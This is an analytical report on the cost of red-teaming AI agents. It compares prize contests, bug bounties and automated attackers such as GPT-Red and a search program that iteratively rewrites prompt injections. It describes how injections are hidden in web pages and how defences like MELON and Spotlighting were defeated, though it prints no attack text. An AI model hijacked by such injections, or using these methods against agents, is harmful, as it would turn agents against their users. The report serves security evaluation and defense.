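None of these notices gives the number of working attacks the testers found, so they don't show the price per working attack. That price would vary widely with the target. At £1,600 a day, a tester who finds four working attacks a day costs £400 per attack, and one who takes five days to find one costs £8,000.

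Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that in 2024 clever red teamers could usually jailbreak even the toughest chatbots within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). On that rough evidence, a first jailbreak would have cost about a day's fee, plus the cost of scoping and reporting. He says models have become substantially more robust since then.

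### How the Gray Swan contest worked

Much better figures are available for the Gray Swan contest. Dziemian and colleagues prepared 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operated a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The 13 target models came from nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

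Each contestant saw the models under random false names and in a different order, so that the famous ones would not attract all the attacks. Contestants wrote an injection in a web page, watched the agent's response, and could try as often as they liked before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Four of the scenarios served as a pilot, and the final results cover the other 37.

Excluding exact duplicates, the 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or one in 31. The type of agent mattered less than the model. A success took about 21 attempts against tool-using agents, 32 against agents operating a computer and 40 against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder because they came from transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble what the models saw in safety training.

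Dividing the $40,000 prize pool by the contest's counts gives a very low price, even for Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model:

| Target | Attempts per success | Prize money per success | Prize money per broken scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 31 | $4.63 | about $105 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200 | $29 | $136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | $1.73 | $78 |

The rows for single models assign every attempt an equal share of the pool, about 15 cents, because the published results do not split the prizes by model. The last column counts a scenario once for each model that failed it. For all 13 models together, that count is an estimate. Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark contains 2,679 successful attacks, with up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. At an average of about seven, that implies roughly 380 broken combinations. Counting each of the 37 scenarios only once raises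 the price per scenario to about $1,080.

The price per success differs by a factor of seventeen between the two models, but the price per broken scenario differs by less than a factor of two, because so many of the successes against Gemini were repeats.

All of these figures would be higher if they counted only repeatable attacks. The contest tested each attack only once. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. If half work a second time, a repeatable attack costs about $9 in prize money instead of $4.63.

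An earlier contest had a similar cost per break. In spring 2025, Gray Swan ran a challenge that had a wider range of targets, included attacks typed directly into the chat, and offered $171,800 in prizes. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts and achieved more than 62,000 breaks, according to Gray Swan. That is about 29 attempts and $2.77 in prize money per break.

### What the prizes leave out

At $1.30 to the pound, $40,000 would have hired one tester at £1,600 a day for about 19 days. It instead drew three weeks of work from 464 people, but the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes alike. Those 50 averaged about 150 successes each, while the other 414 averaged around two or three.

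Nobody published the hours the contestants worked, but a guess shows how much the prizes might understate the cost of their labour. If each attempt took one minute, the contest used about 4,500 hours of labour and paid $8.84 an hour before tax. The same hours would have cost about £340,000, or £39 per success, at the contractor's rate of £600 a day, and about £905,000, or £105 per success, at the supplier's rate of £1,600. These totals are 11 and 29 times the prize pool. A success against Claude Opus 4.5 would have taken 200 minutes and cost between £250 and £670. Contestants who only changed a word or two between attempts may have needed much less than a minute, and those who stopped to think needed more.

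Prize rules tend to concentrate the money further. In Gray Swan's 2025 *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, half of the prize pool, $86,000, went to the people highest on the leaderboards. Another $45,000 was to be split among successful breaks. For example, if contestants made 3,000 breaks in the first two weeks, each break would earn $5. But contestants were paid only if they earned at least $100 in total, and smaller amounts carried over to later contests. The rest of the pool went to bonuses for being first to break every target on a model, payments to newcomers, and prizes for finding harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused.

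Microsoft's contest for attacks on an email agent offered $10,000 in total, all of it to the top four teams, according to the company's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024). Its *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports 621 registrations, so nearly everyone who took part must have worked for free.

Even a successful regular contestant can earn little. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers* describes a 23-year-old security engineer who made $10,000 in almost a year from more than 1,000 Gray Swan challenges, or less than $10 per challenge. He said he started because he enjoyed watching the models fail. Others may hope for a job. Gray Swan promised the ten people with the most breaks in 2025 a faster route to interviews with the company and the UK AI Security Institute, and by that June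 it had hired more than ten contractors from its contestants, according to Gray Swan (2025). A supplier of hired testers would have to fund the training and job trial that those contestants in effect did on their own time.

Contestants supply only part of the labour. Someone has to invent the scenarios, copy software repositories, build web pages for the agents to use and write criteria for the judges. In the 2025 challenge, government experts helped calibrate the automated judges and reviewed appeals by hand. Organisers or sponsors also pay to run the target models. The published costs of the indirect prompt injection contest, which involved 272,000 runs, include none of these expenses.

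A British contract suggests how much preparation can cost. Stotles' *AISI DSIT offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement* lists a £440,000 award to Gray Swan for building hacking tests and a set of scenarios that measure how easily attackers can get past an agent's safeguards. Only part of the award is for agent scenarios, and nothing links it to this contest. But if a quarter of that sum were spent on scenarios for a contest of the same size, it would add about £13 to the cost of each of the 8,648 successes, which is more than the prize money per success.

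The average also depends on where contestants spent their time. The 2025 rules gave no extra points for breaking the same scenario on the same model twice, so contestants gained most by moving on to the next easy target. Microsoft encouraged the opposite by giving extra points for solving levels that few teams had solved. In the indirect prompt injection contest, Gemini received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 only 12,000, although similar numbers of people attacked most of the models. A contest in which people concentrate on easy targets will report a low average price, and a developer whose model is hard to break should expect to pay more.

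### Why one more attack can cost less than the average

An organiser who has already promised $40,000 in prizes pays no more prize money for the 8,649th success, only the cost of running the agent and judging the result. Where contestants share a fixed sum, each extra success reduces the payout for the others. Dividing the prize pool by the number of successes can therefore overstate the cost of the next successful attack, even though it leaves out a lot of labour.

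Contestants also spend less effort per attack once they find one that works. One person submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The first may have taken hours of experimenting, while the others needed changes of only a sentence or a few words. A buyer could get more attacks of that kind for almost nothing, but a different one might cost far more than $4.63.

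The prize money bought more than successful attacks. Developers received the attack data on their own models, and CAISI received data on contestants' strategies to improve its own security tests. Dziemian and colleagues also used the failed attacks to compare the 13 models. Dividing the whole prize pool by the number of successful attacks assigns none of the cost to these other benefits.

### The 2026 relaunch

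Gray Swan started a new indirect prompt injection contest on October 20, 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The contest has new scenarios each week until November 2. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes the prize pool as the largest yet. If contestants produced the same number of successes as in the $40,000 contest, the prize money per success would rise from $4.63 to about $35. They would need about 65,000 successes to keep it at $4.63.

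The size of a prize pool is a poor guide to how hard the models are to break, because sponsors decide how much to offer. Gray Swan's first contest, for jailbreaks, paid $40,000 for 100,000 attempts (Gray Swan, 2024), or 40 cents each. The price per attempt fell to about 10 cents in spring 2025, then rose to 15 cents in the indirect prompt injection contest. These changes do not correspond to how robust the models were.

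Fredrikson's description of the work is better evidence that human attacks are getting more expensive. Kahn reports that preparing test environments and attacks for agents takes much more technical skill than persuading a chatbot to write something forbidden. A lawyer from Melbourne once became the top performer through that kind of persuasion. An attacker might now have to hide text on a website or post an image to a forum where an agent will find it, and fewer people are both able and willing to do this. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people interested.

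Gray Swan is therefore spending money on training as well as prizes. The new site has challenges for beginners, certificates and a way to move from the contests into commissioned testing. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

Safety measures add another expense that chatbot contests hardly had. Gray Swan and outside testers try to escape from the simulated environments, and the company monitors the agents for signs of escape. A person must stay in charge of each agent, and Gray Swan bars contestants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

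The public contest uses only models with guardrails. For the earlier contest, the organisers asked vendors to switch off separate filters and classifiers. If the guardrails now include these, each successful attack should take more work. Developers who want a model tested without guardrails can use Gray Swan's private arenas, where vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements.

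## Bug bounties and the cost of checking reports

A company that hires a tester at £1,600 a day pays even for days when the tester finds nothing. With a bug bounty, it publishes a list of the flaws it wants to hear about and a range of rewards, and pays only for reports that are valid and new. The outsiders who search for these flaws, usually called hunters, earn nothing for failed attempts or for a real flaw that someone else reported first.

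In return, the company gives up some control over its total spending. A contest organiser fixes the prize pool in advance, while a company that pays $7,500 per flaw owes $75,000 for ten flaws and $750,000 for a hundred. It can still limit the bill by deciding how much to pay for each flaw. OpenAI sets the rewards in its safety programme at its own discretion, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A hunter who finds a real flaw may therefore get much less than the advertised maximum.

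### When a search is worth the hunter's time

A hunter who only wants the money should search when

chance of an accepted report × reward > cost of searching.

To be paid, a hunter has to find a flaw, report it before anyone else and persuade the company that it qualifies. Suppose a hunter puts the chances of these at 50%, 50% and 80% for a prompt injection that pays $7,500. The chance of being paid is then 20%, and the expected payment is $1,500, or about two days' pay for a British contractor at £600 a day. If the company pays only $500 for the flaw, the expected payment is $100, or about an hour's pay.

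A developer's own testing lowers a bounty hunter's chance of being paid. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which applied to its AI products until late 2025, offered no reward for issues the company already knew about. Under such a rule, hunters earn nothing for an attack that the developer's automated attacker found first. If internal testing halves the chance that a report is new, the company has to double its rewards to keep the same hunters interested.

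### What the programmes pay for

Prompt injections fit less neatly into a bug bounty than ordinary software flaws do. An engineer can usually fix an ordinary flaw, such as a missing permission check that lets one customer read another's files, by changing some code. With a prompt injection, blocking one wording may leave many others that work. When OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues on the grounds that they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported.

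In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty that covers prompt injection (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts attacks that make a user's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, if they work at least half the time. That is a stricter test than in the Gray Swan contest, where an attack had to work only once.

The safety programme also covers some other agent failures, such as carrying out a forbidden action on OpenAI's website at scale. Jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that only make a model swear or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI handles the more dangerous ones in private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is one that defeats all of its biology safety tests.

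Google has had a dedicated bounty for its AI products since October 2025. Rewards depend on the harm an attack does and the importance of the product, so a prompt injection that changed a user's data should qualify like any other attack with that result. SecurityWeek lists the amounts for each type of product. A single flaw can earn up to $30,000, including bonuses for good reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

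| Programme | Flaw | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | critical software flaw in a core product | $30,000 |
| OpenAI, security | exceptional critical flaw | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | prompt injection or other abuse of an agent | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology (private) | universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Google, AI products | attack that changes a user's account or data | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
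| Google, AI products | theft of sensitive data | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |

Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for verified universal jailbreaks of its Claude models, and that Microsoft has also extended its bounties to AI.

The highest amounts in the table date from November 2026. OpenAI had already raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the path to AGI*). The new rules kept that base but added bonuses that bring the total to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Rewards for less spectacular flaws rose more in proportion. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with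 bonuses*). High-quality reports can earn more, and a five-tier loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to hunters in higher tiers.

This increase applies to the security programme. The $7,500 maximum for safety reports, which dates from March, is less than a twentieth of the new security maximum. OpenAI may move a report from one programme to the other, so a prompt injection that also exposes a conventional software flaw might earn more. But the $172,000 figure is probably irrelevant to most prompt injections.

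### What hunters actually receive

Few hunters earn close to the maximum. In spring 2026, OpenAI's top security reward was $100,000, but its payouts over the previous three months averaged $590.95, according to Quinn. Using the maximum as the price of a flaw would have overstated it by a factor of about 170. The first two safety rewards averaged $500. Even if the November increase quadrupled the average security payout, the average would be only about $2,400.

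The gap is smaller for Google's Chrome browser, where hunters look for serious flaws in a mature product. Google (2025) received 337 valid, unique reports about Chrome in 2024 and paid $3.4 million, or about $10,100 per report. The largest reward was $100,115.

Averages for other programmes use different denominators:

| Programme | Average | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security, early 2026 | $591 | each rewarded report |
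| OpenAI, safety, first days | $500 | each of two rewarded reports |
| Chrome, 2024 | about $10,100 | each valid, unique report |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | about $2,000 | each report processed, valid or not |
| Google's AI hacking event, April 2025 | about $5,700 | each report filed |

The Google Cloud average comes from VPNCentral's *Google paid a record $17.1 million for bug reports in 2025*, which gives 1,774 reports and $3,574,399 in rewards. The invitation-only AI event in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The event's rewards are the closest thing to a market price for flaws in AI products, though they cover all kinds of flaws and a select group of hunters.

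Invited hunters seem to produce much more valuable reports. At a similar event for cloud products, Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each. If the annual cloud totals include that event, Google paid only about $1,200 each for the remaining 1,644 reports. Payments for AI flaws may be even more lopsided. Google had paid a little over $430,000 for them in total by October 2025, so if that sum includes the Tokyo event, it had paid very little through its standing offer to everyone else.

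Payments per hunter are uneven too. Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, according to heise online's *Google*, or about $22,900 each on average. The top earner received $811,000. The average excludes everyone who searched for bugs and earned nothing.

None of these totals gives an acceptance rate. OpenAI had rewarded 417 security bugs by spring 2026, but that count excludes the reports OpenAI read and rejected. Checking those reports may cost more than the rewards.

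### What happens when searching gets cheap

Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. The triage cost per valid finding is the cost of checking one report divided by the share of reports that are valid. A hypothetical programme that receives 1,000 reports, spends $50 checking each and finds 2% valid would spend $50,000 on triage for 20 valid findings, or $2,500 each. If the average reward were $500, triage would account for five sixths of the total cost.

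Duplicates raise the cost further. If half of those 20 findings repeat flaws that the company already knows about, it has spent $5,000 on triage for each new flaw. Hunters who run the same model on the same product may well find the same flaws, which lowers their earnings too. If ten of them find the same $500 flaw and only the first gets paid, they earn an average of $50 each.

Low odds of acceptance discourage bad reports only while writing a report takes effort. Suppose a hunter can generate and send one for $1. If the reward is $500, the hunter profits on average from sending any report with more than a 0.2% chance of being accepted. At that threshold, the hunter breaks even with one valid report in 500, while the company spends $25,000 triaging all 500 to find it. Raising the reward to $5,000 makes the problem worse because it lowers the threshold to 0.02%.

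Even a small penalty for bad reports raises the threshold a lot. If each rejected report costs the hunter $10, for instance because lower standing reduces later bonuses, the threshold at a $500 reward rises from 0.2% to about 2.2%. Loyalty tiers and quality bonuses, like those OpenAI introduced in November, could have this effect even though OpenAI doesn't charge for bad reports. But a hunter who has no standing to lose, or who can easily open another account, can ignore the penalty.

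Prompt injections are also hard to triage because the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Someone has to repeat the attack to apply OpenAI's 50% rule. If an attack passes when at least five of ten runs succeed, one with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 70% has about a 5% chance of failing. More runs would reduce both errors but raise the cost per report.

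Companies can automate some of this checking. In the 1,000-report example, suppose screening software costs $1 per report, passes 95% of the valid reports and rejects 95% of the invalid ones. People would then have 68 reports to check, 19 of them valid. The total cost of checking would fall from $50,000 to $4,400, or about $230 per valid finding, and the company would miss one valid report. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's engineers already use its models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, but OpenAI has not published how much this saves.

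### Programmes that closed or changed their rules

The best-documented case is curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Its bug bounty started in 2019 and paid out over $100,000 in total, according to Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop*. In the first half of 2025, the project received about two reports a week. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), by curl's lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg, reports that roughly 20% were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities.

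At that rate, curl's volunteers read about 50 reports to find two or three real flaws. Removing all the obvious AI slop before the volunteers read it would have raised the share of genuine reports only from 5% to just over 6%. Most of the bad reports looked as if people had written them, although Stenberg suspected that many of those also came from AI.

The volume rose in January 2026, when curl received seven reports within sixteen hours and had 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Even spread over the whole month, 20 reports would be more than twice the earlier rate. The project had already threatened to ban people who sent AI slop, with little effect. It ended the bounty at the end of January, though it still accepts reports. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*,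 the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'".

AI had also helped curl. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Those reports presumably came from people who checked the model's findings before sending them. A ban on AI would have prevented many of these fixes, while removing the reward mainly discourages people who send reports hoping for a quick payment. It may also drive away some skilled bug hunters who do the work for a living.

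Google had the same problem despite having far more money and staff. On October 1, 2026, its open-source bounty program, which pays $100 to $31,337, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It gave no counts. In March, it had warned about a surge of AI-generated reports that included hallucinated bugs and low-impact issues (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

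The pause does not cover reports about the software supply chain. Flaws closely tied to Google's AI products go to other bounties, and Google encouraged bug hunters to use its other programmes during the pause. Google plans to give an update on the programme in early 2027.

By May 2026, Google had cut standard rewards for Chrome bugs because AI tools made it easy to write detailed reports of little value, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Google asked for short, reproducible reports with a working demonstration, and gave extra credit for suggested fixes. In October it partly reversed the cuts, quadrupling base rates for memory safety flaws, which are errors in how a program handles a computer's memory (Kovacs, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, 2026). This reversal and the increase in Android rewards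 suggest that Google is willing to pay more for difficult findings even as it tries to attract fewer reports.

Other programmes have restricted access. GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). ThaiCERT also mentions a temporary pause at the Internet Bug Bounty.

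These cases concern ordinary software, and a bounty for prompt injections may work differently. A triager can test an injection by running it on the agent, without understanding thousands of lines of code. But an automated attacker can produce many variations of an injection that works. The company then has to decide whether a reworded attack counts as a new finding, and if it pays for each version, hunters have an incentive to submit them all.

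### Shared blind spots and the case for human hunters

Kara Sprague, chief executive of HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, thinks automation will make human hunters more valuable. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, Sprague (2026) argues that AI has made routine findings cheap, but that hunters and developers who rely on the same few models will all miss the same flaws. She says running one model a hundred times produces variations on the same ideas, while thousands of independent people start from different ones.

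HackerOne has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since its business depends on companies paying outside hunters. Sprague's main evidence is that hunters earned more than $47 million through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. She says payouts would be falling if AI were replacing people. But payouts could also have risen because hunters used AI to find more flaws, companies had more software to test, or rewards went up. The total also doesn't show whether people found flaws that a model would have missed.

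Google's payouts rose by 45% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of paid researchers rose by 13%. The average researcher therefore earned about 28% more, which could be due to more skilled work, better tools or higher rewards.

Early versions of GPT-Red produced a narrow range of attacks, which supports part of Sprague's argument. But OpenAI widened the range by changing the training, so automated attacks don't have to be narrow. Human hunters can miss attacks too, as the automated attacker for Atlas showed. A fair test would compare the distinct attacks that people and several models find on the same agent.

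Sprague's claim about triage is better supported. HackerOne's customers cut the time they took to fix critical vulnerabilities by roughly 70% over the past year, but their backlog of unresolved critical bugs still grew because new ones arrived faster than they fixed them. She says most of the delay comes before the repair, when someone has to confirm the flaw, judge its importance and send it to the right team.

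HackerOne now gives priority to hunters with a record of valid, reproducible and new findings, and Sprague acknowledges that everyone else, which includes newcomers, waits longer. This could save a lot of triage time. But if human hunters are valuable because they have different ideas, a company that follows this rule may be slowest to review the reports that would help it most.

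## How many attacks people and machines find on the same targets

The costs of human testers and automated attackers are hard to compare if they attacked different agents. Three studies have compared people and automated attackers on the same targets. Automation did better on a practice site called Crucible in April 2025, people did better in *The Attacker Moves Second* that October, and OpenAI's GPT-Red beat people by a wide margin in July 2026. None of the three gave both sides the same budget or published both sides' costs. A fourth study recorded costs, but its testers attacked a university's computer network rather than an AI agent.

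### Crucible, where users chose their own method

Crucible is a free website, run by the company Dreadnode, where anyone can practise attacking language models. In a typical challenge, the user tries to extract a secret from a chatbot that guards it. Users can type messages themselves or write a program to send them, for which Dreadnode supplies sample code. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. The users attacked the models directly rather than through indirect prompt injection, although a few of the chatbots had tools such as a database.

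The study counts one user's work on one challenge as a single case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases where they used any automation and 47.6% of cases where they worked only by hand. Mulla and colleagues report that 5.2% of users automated, but that figure matches the share of cases that involved automation (347 of about 6,600).

Users chose for themselves whether to automate. Those who did knew how to program and cared enough about a practice challenge to write code for it, so they may well have been better attackers to begin with. They did not simply pick easier challenges, because reweighting the manual success rates to match the mix of challenges on which people automated still gives an average of about 48%.

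Effort is harder to separate from method. Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the traffic who was running a program. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to help sort the rest. A person who gave up after five messages therefore counts as a manual failure, and a program that stopped after five would probably count as manual too.

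The paper gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average can't cover all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the dataset. If the manual average is right, manual sessions account for about 152,000 attempts and automated sessions for about 63,000, or 72 per session. On those estimates, manual sessions took roughly 50 attempts per solved case and automated sessions took 260.

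Those figures allow a rough cost comparison. If a manual attempt takes a minute and labour costs $60 an hour, 50 attempts cost $50. Automated attempts at two cents each cost about $5 for 260, plus $60 for an hour spent writing the program. Automation would cost more for one challenge but much less for ten, provided the same program worked on all of them.

Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn that this difference is partly a selection effect, since few people would write a program for something they can solve by hand in five minutes. Programs did better on challenges that required persistence. On one challenge, a program failed 613 times before it got the secret from a database.

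Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the approach and programs try the variations. Their own figures don't directly support this, since users who mixed manual and automated sessions on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. But people may have turned to automation because they had already failed by hand, which would make the combination look worse than it is.

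### One search program against 500 contestants

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For those that protect agents, they used both a search program and a contest with more than 500 participants.

The program keeps a pool of candidate injections. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some earlier attempts with their results and writes new versions. The program runs the target on them, and another model scores each result from 1 to 10. The most promising versions then guide later rounds. A search could use up to 800 queries (runs of the target).

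Contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes. The winner received $8,000, and whoever found the shortest successful attack on a challenge received $200. Together, the contestants beat all 40 challenges, so each challenge cost about $500 in prize money. They spent some of their effort shortening attacks that already worked, which was unnecessary for the search program.

The contest and the search overlapped in 29 scenarios. Each scenario combines a model, a defence, a task and an attacker's goal. The organisers chose one pair of task and goal for each defence, so the 29 scenarios cover only a handful of these pairs.

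| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best of the three people who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, one run per scenario | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | below 69% |

The program broke 20 scenarios (69%), and the best contestant broke about two more. With so few scenarios, chance could move the program's result by about 17 percentage points either way, so the gap between the two is weak evidence of which is stronger. The gap between the program and the whole group of contestants is too large to attribute to chance, but it has another explanation.

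A scenario counted as broken by people if any contestant succeeded. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of breaking a scenario, and their chances are independent, at least one will succeed 99.5% of the time. The program had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues report that its results varied a lot between runs and expect that several runs would have improved them significantly. A second run would have raised its success rate from 69% to 90% if its failures were purely bad luck, but more runs would have changed nothing if the nine scenarios it failed to break needed an attack it would never generate.

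The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of its limit of 800. Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would be more useful in parallel searches than in longer ones. If they are right, four searches of 200 queries should work better than one of 800, but they did not test this.

On the larger set of scenarios that only the program attacked, the median number of queries before a first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. Those medians leave out every scenario the program failed to break, so they understate the number of queries needed per success. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, a defence that marks the trusted parts of the agent's input, the program broke 47% of scenarios, with a median of about 74 queries. If every failed search had run to 800 queries, the program would have used about 980 queries for each scenario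 it broke (treating the median as an average). Stopping each search at 200 queries would have cut that to about 300 and probably lost few successes.

Nasr and colleagues published no dollar cost for the search. At an assumed ten cents per query for the attacker and target together, 29 full searches would cost $2,320, or $116 for each of the 20 broken scenarios. That is well below the contest's $500, but the contest also broke the nine scenarios that the program could not, so a developer can't expect to find attacks on those nine for $116 each.

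The paper gives several reasons to distrust its comparison. Contestants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have submitted the same attack repeatedly, so the average success rate understates what a good attacker can do. Human and automated attempts differ so much in cost that counting them together means little. Contestants also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, while the program followed the same procedure on each.

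The contest's success rates show how much this uneven effort matters. Nasr and colleagues ran each challenge with and without the defence, and contestants did not know which agents were defended. In 17 of 30 cases, they succeeded more often against the defended agent. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, their success rate was 9.3% without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. Different people may have attacked the two versions, or contestants may have reused what had worked on one of them. Either explanation is more likely than a filter making an agent easier to hijack.

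How much an attacker knows about the defence can matter as much as whether the attacker is a person or a program. MELON, another of the defences, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. With the agent running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the program broke MELON in 76% of scenarios, and in 95% when it also had full details of how MELON works.

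### What the GPT-Red figures count

OpenAI reported the largest gap between people and machines. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on OpenAI's own copy of the Gray Swan contest on indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to the July 2026 announcement, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people succeeded on 13%. GPT-Red had not been trained on any of the scenarios.

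In the accompanying paper, Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attack from each test case, had a model write a new one, and reported the average attack success rate. That average is a different measure from the share of scenarios broken at least once, which the announcement's "84% of scenarios" seems to describe.

The human figure can't be the share of scenarios that contestants together broke. The benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues built from the contest contains 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine per scenario. Contestants must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios, or 32% of all 41. The real share was higher, because GPT-5.1 was available only for the last part of the contest. If that part contained half of the 37 main scenarios, contestants together broke at least 70% of those in which they could attack GPT-5.1.

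The 13% also can't be the success rate per attempt, because no model in the contest had a rate above 8.5%. It could be the success rate per submission, which was 12.8% across all 13 models, but GPT-5.1 resisted attacks better than most of them, so its own rate was probably lower.

The best explanation may be that OpenAI replayed the contestants' attacks against GPT-5.1 and averaged the results. Only 4% of the attacks in the benchmark came from successes against GPT-5.1. The rest had worked on other models, so replaying them would mostly measure how well attacks on one model work on another. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the whole benchmark, the success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, and 13% falls well within that range. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation, and its announcement describes people as attacking GPT-5.1 directly.

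On either of these last two readings, 13% is the figure for a typical human attack, while 84% is the figure for the attack GPT-Red chose after testing drafts on the target. The paper's appendix plots success against the number of test queries. GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and it also tended to use more. The paper's text gives no single query budget for the 84% result and no comparable number for people.

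People had query access too, and made about four attempts for every attack they submitted, but those attempts were against whichever model they had chosen to attack. If OpenAI replayed the whole benchmark, most of the attempts were against models other than GPT-5.1.

In the same experiment, GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker and could not test its drafts, roughly matched the human average with a single attack per case. Its success rate rose substantially once it could query the target. So part of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from being able to test its attacks, and its training accounts for only the rest. The single-attack result also suggests that the human average is a low benchmark.

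Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still be better than GPT-Red at some kinds of red teaming, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would not produce. The experiment could not have detected this advantage, because the scenarios and the attacker's goals were fixed in advance.

### ARTEMIS and the price of an hour

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured both the cost and the results of ARTEMIS, an automated attacker they built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model sends other models, up to eight at a time, to investigate machines on a network. ARTEMIS and ten security professionals attacked the same university network of about 8,000 computers. Finding a badly configured server is a different task from hijacking an agent, but the costs can be counted the same way.

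The study's best-known figures for ARTEMIS, second place overall and a cost of $18 an hour against $60 for a professional, come from two different versions. The version that came second used a mix of models from three companies and cost $59 an hour. The $18 version ran on GPT-5 and came seventh, behind five of the ten professionals, and only 55% of its reports were valid.

The $60 an hour corresponds to the average salary of an American penetration tester, $125,034 a year, spread over 40-hour weeks. But Lin and colleagues paid each participant a flat $2,000 for at least ten hours of work, which comes to as much as $200 an hour.

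Both versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. Using the hourly rates for those ten hours gives these prices:

| Attacker | Valid findings | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| Ten professionals, at $60 an hour | 69 | $6,000 | $87 |
| Ten professionals, at the fee paid | 69 | $20,000 | $290 |

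The better version of ARTEMIS costs a little less than people at salary rates, and less than a quarter as much as people at the rate the study paid. The choice of human pay rate affects this comparison more than the difference between the attackers does.

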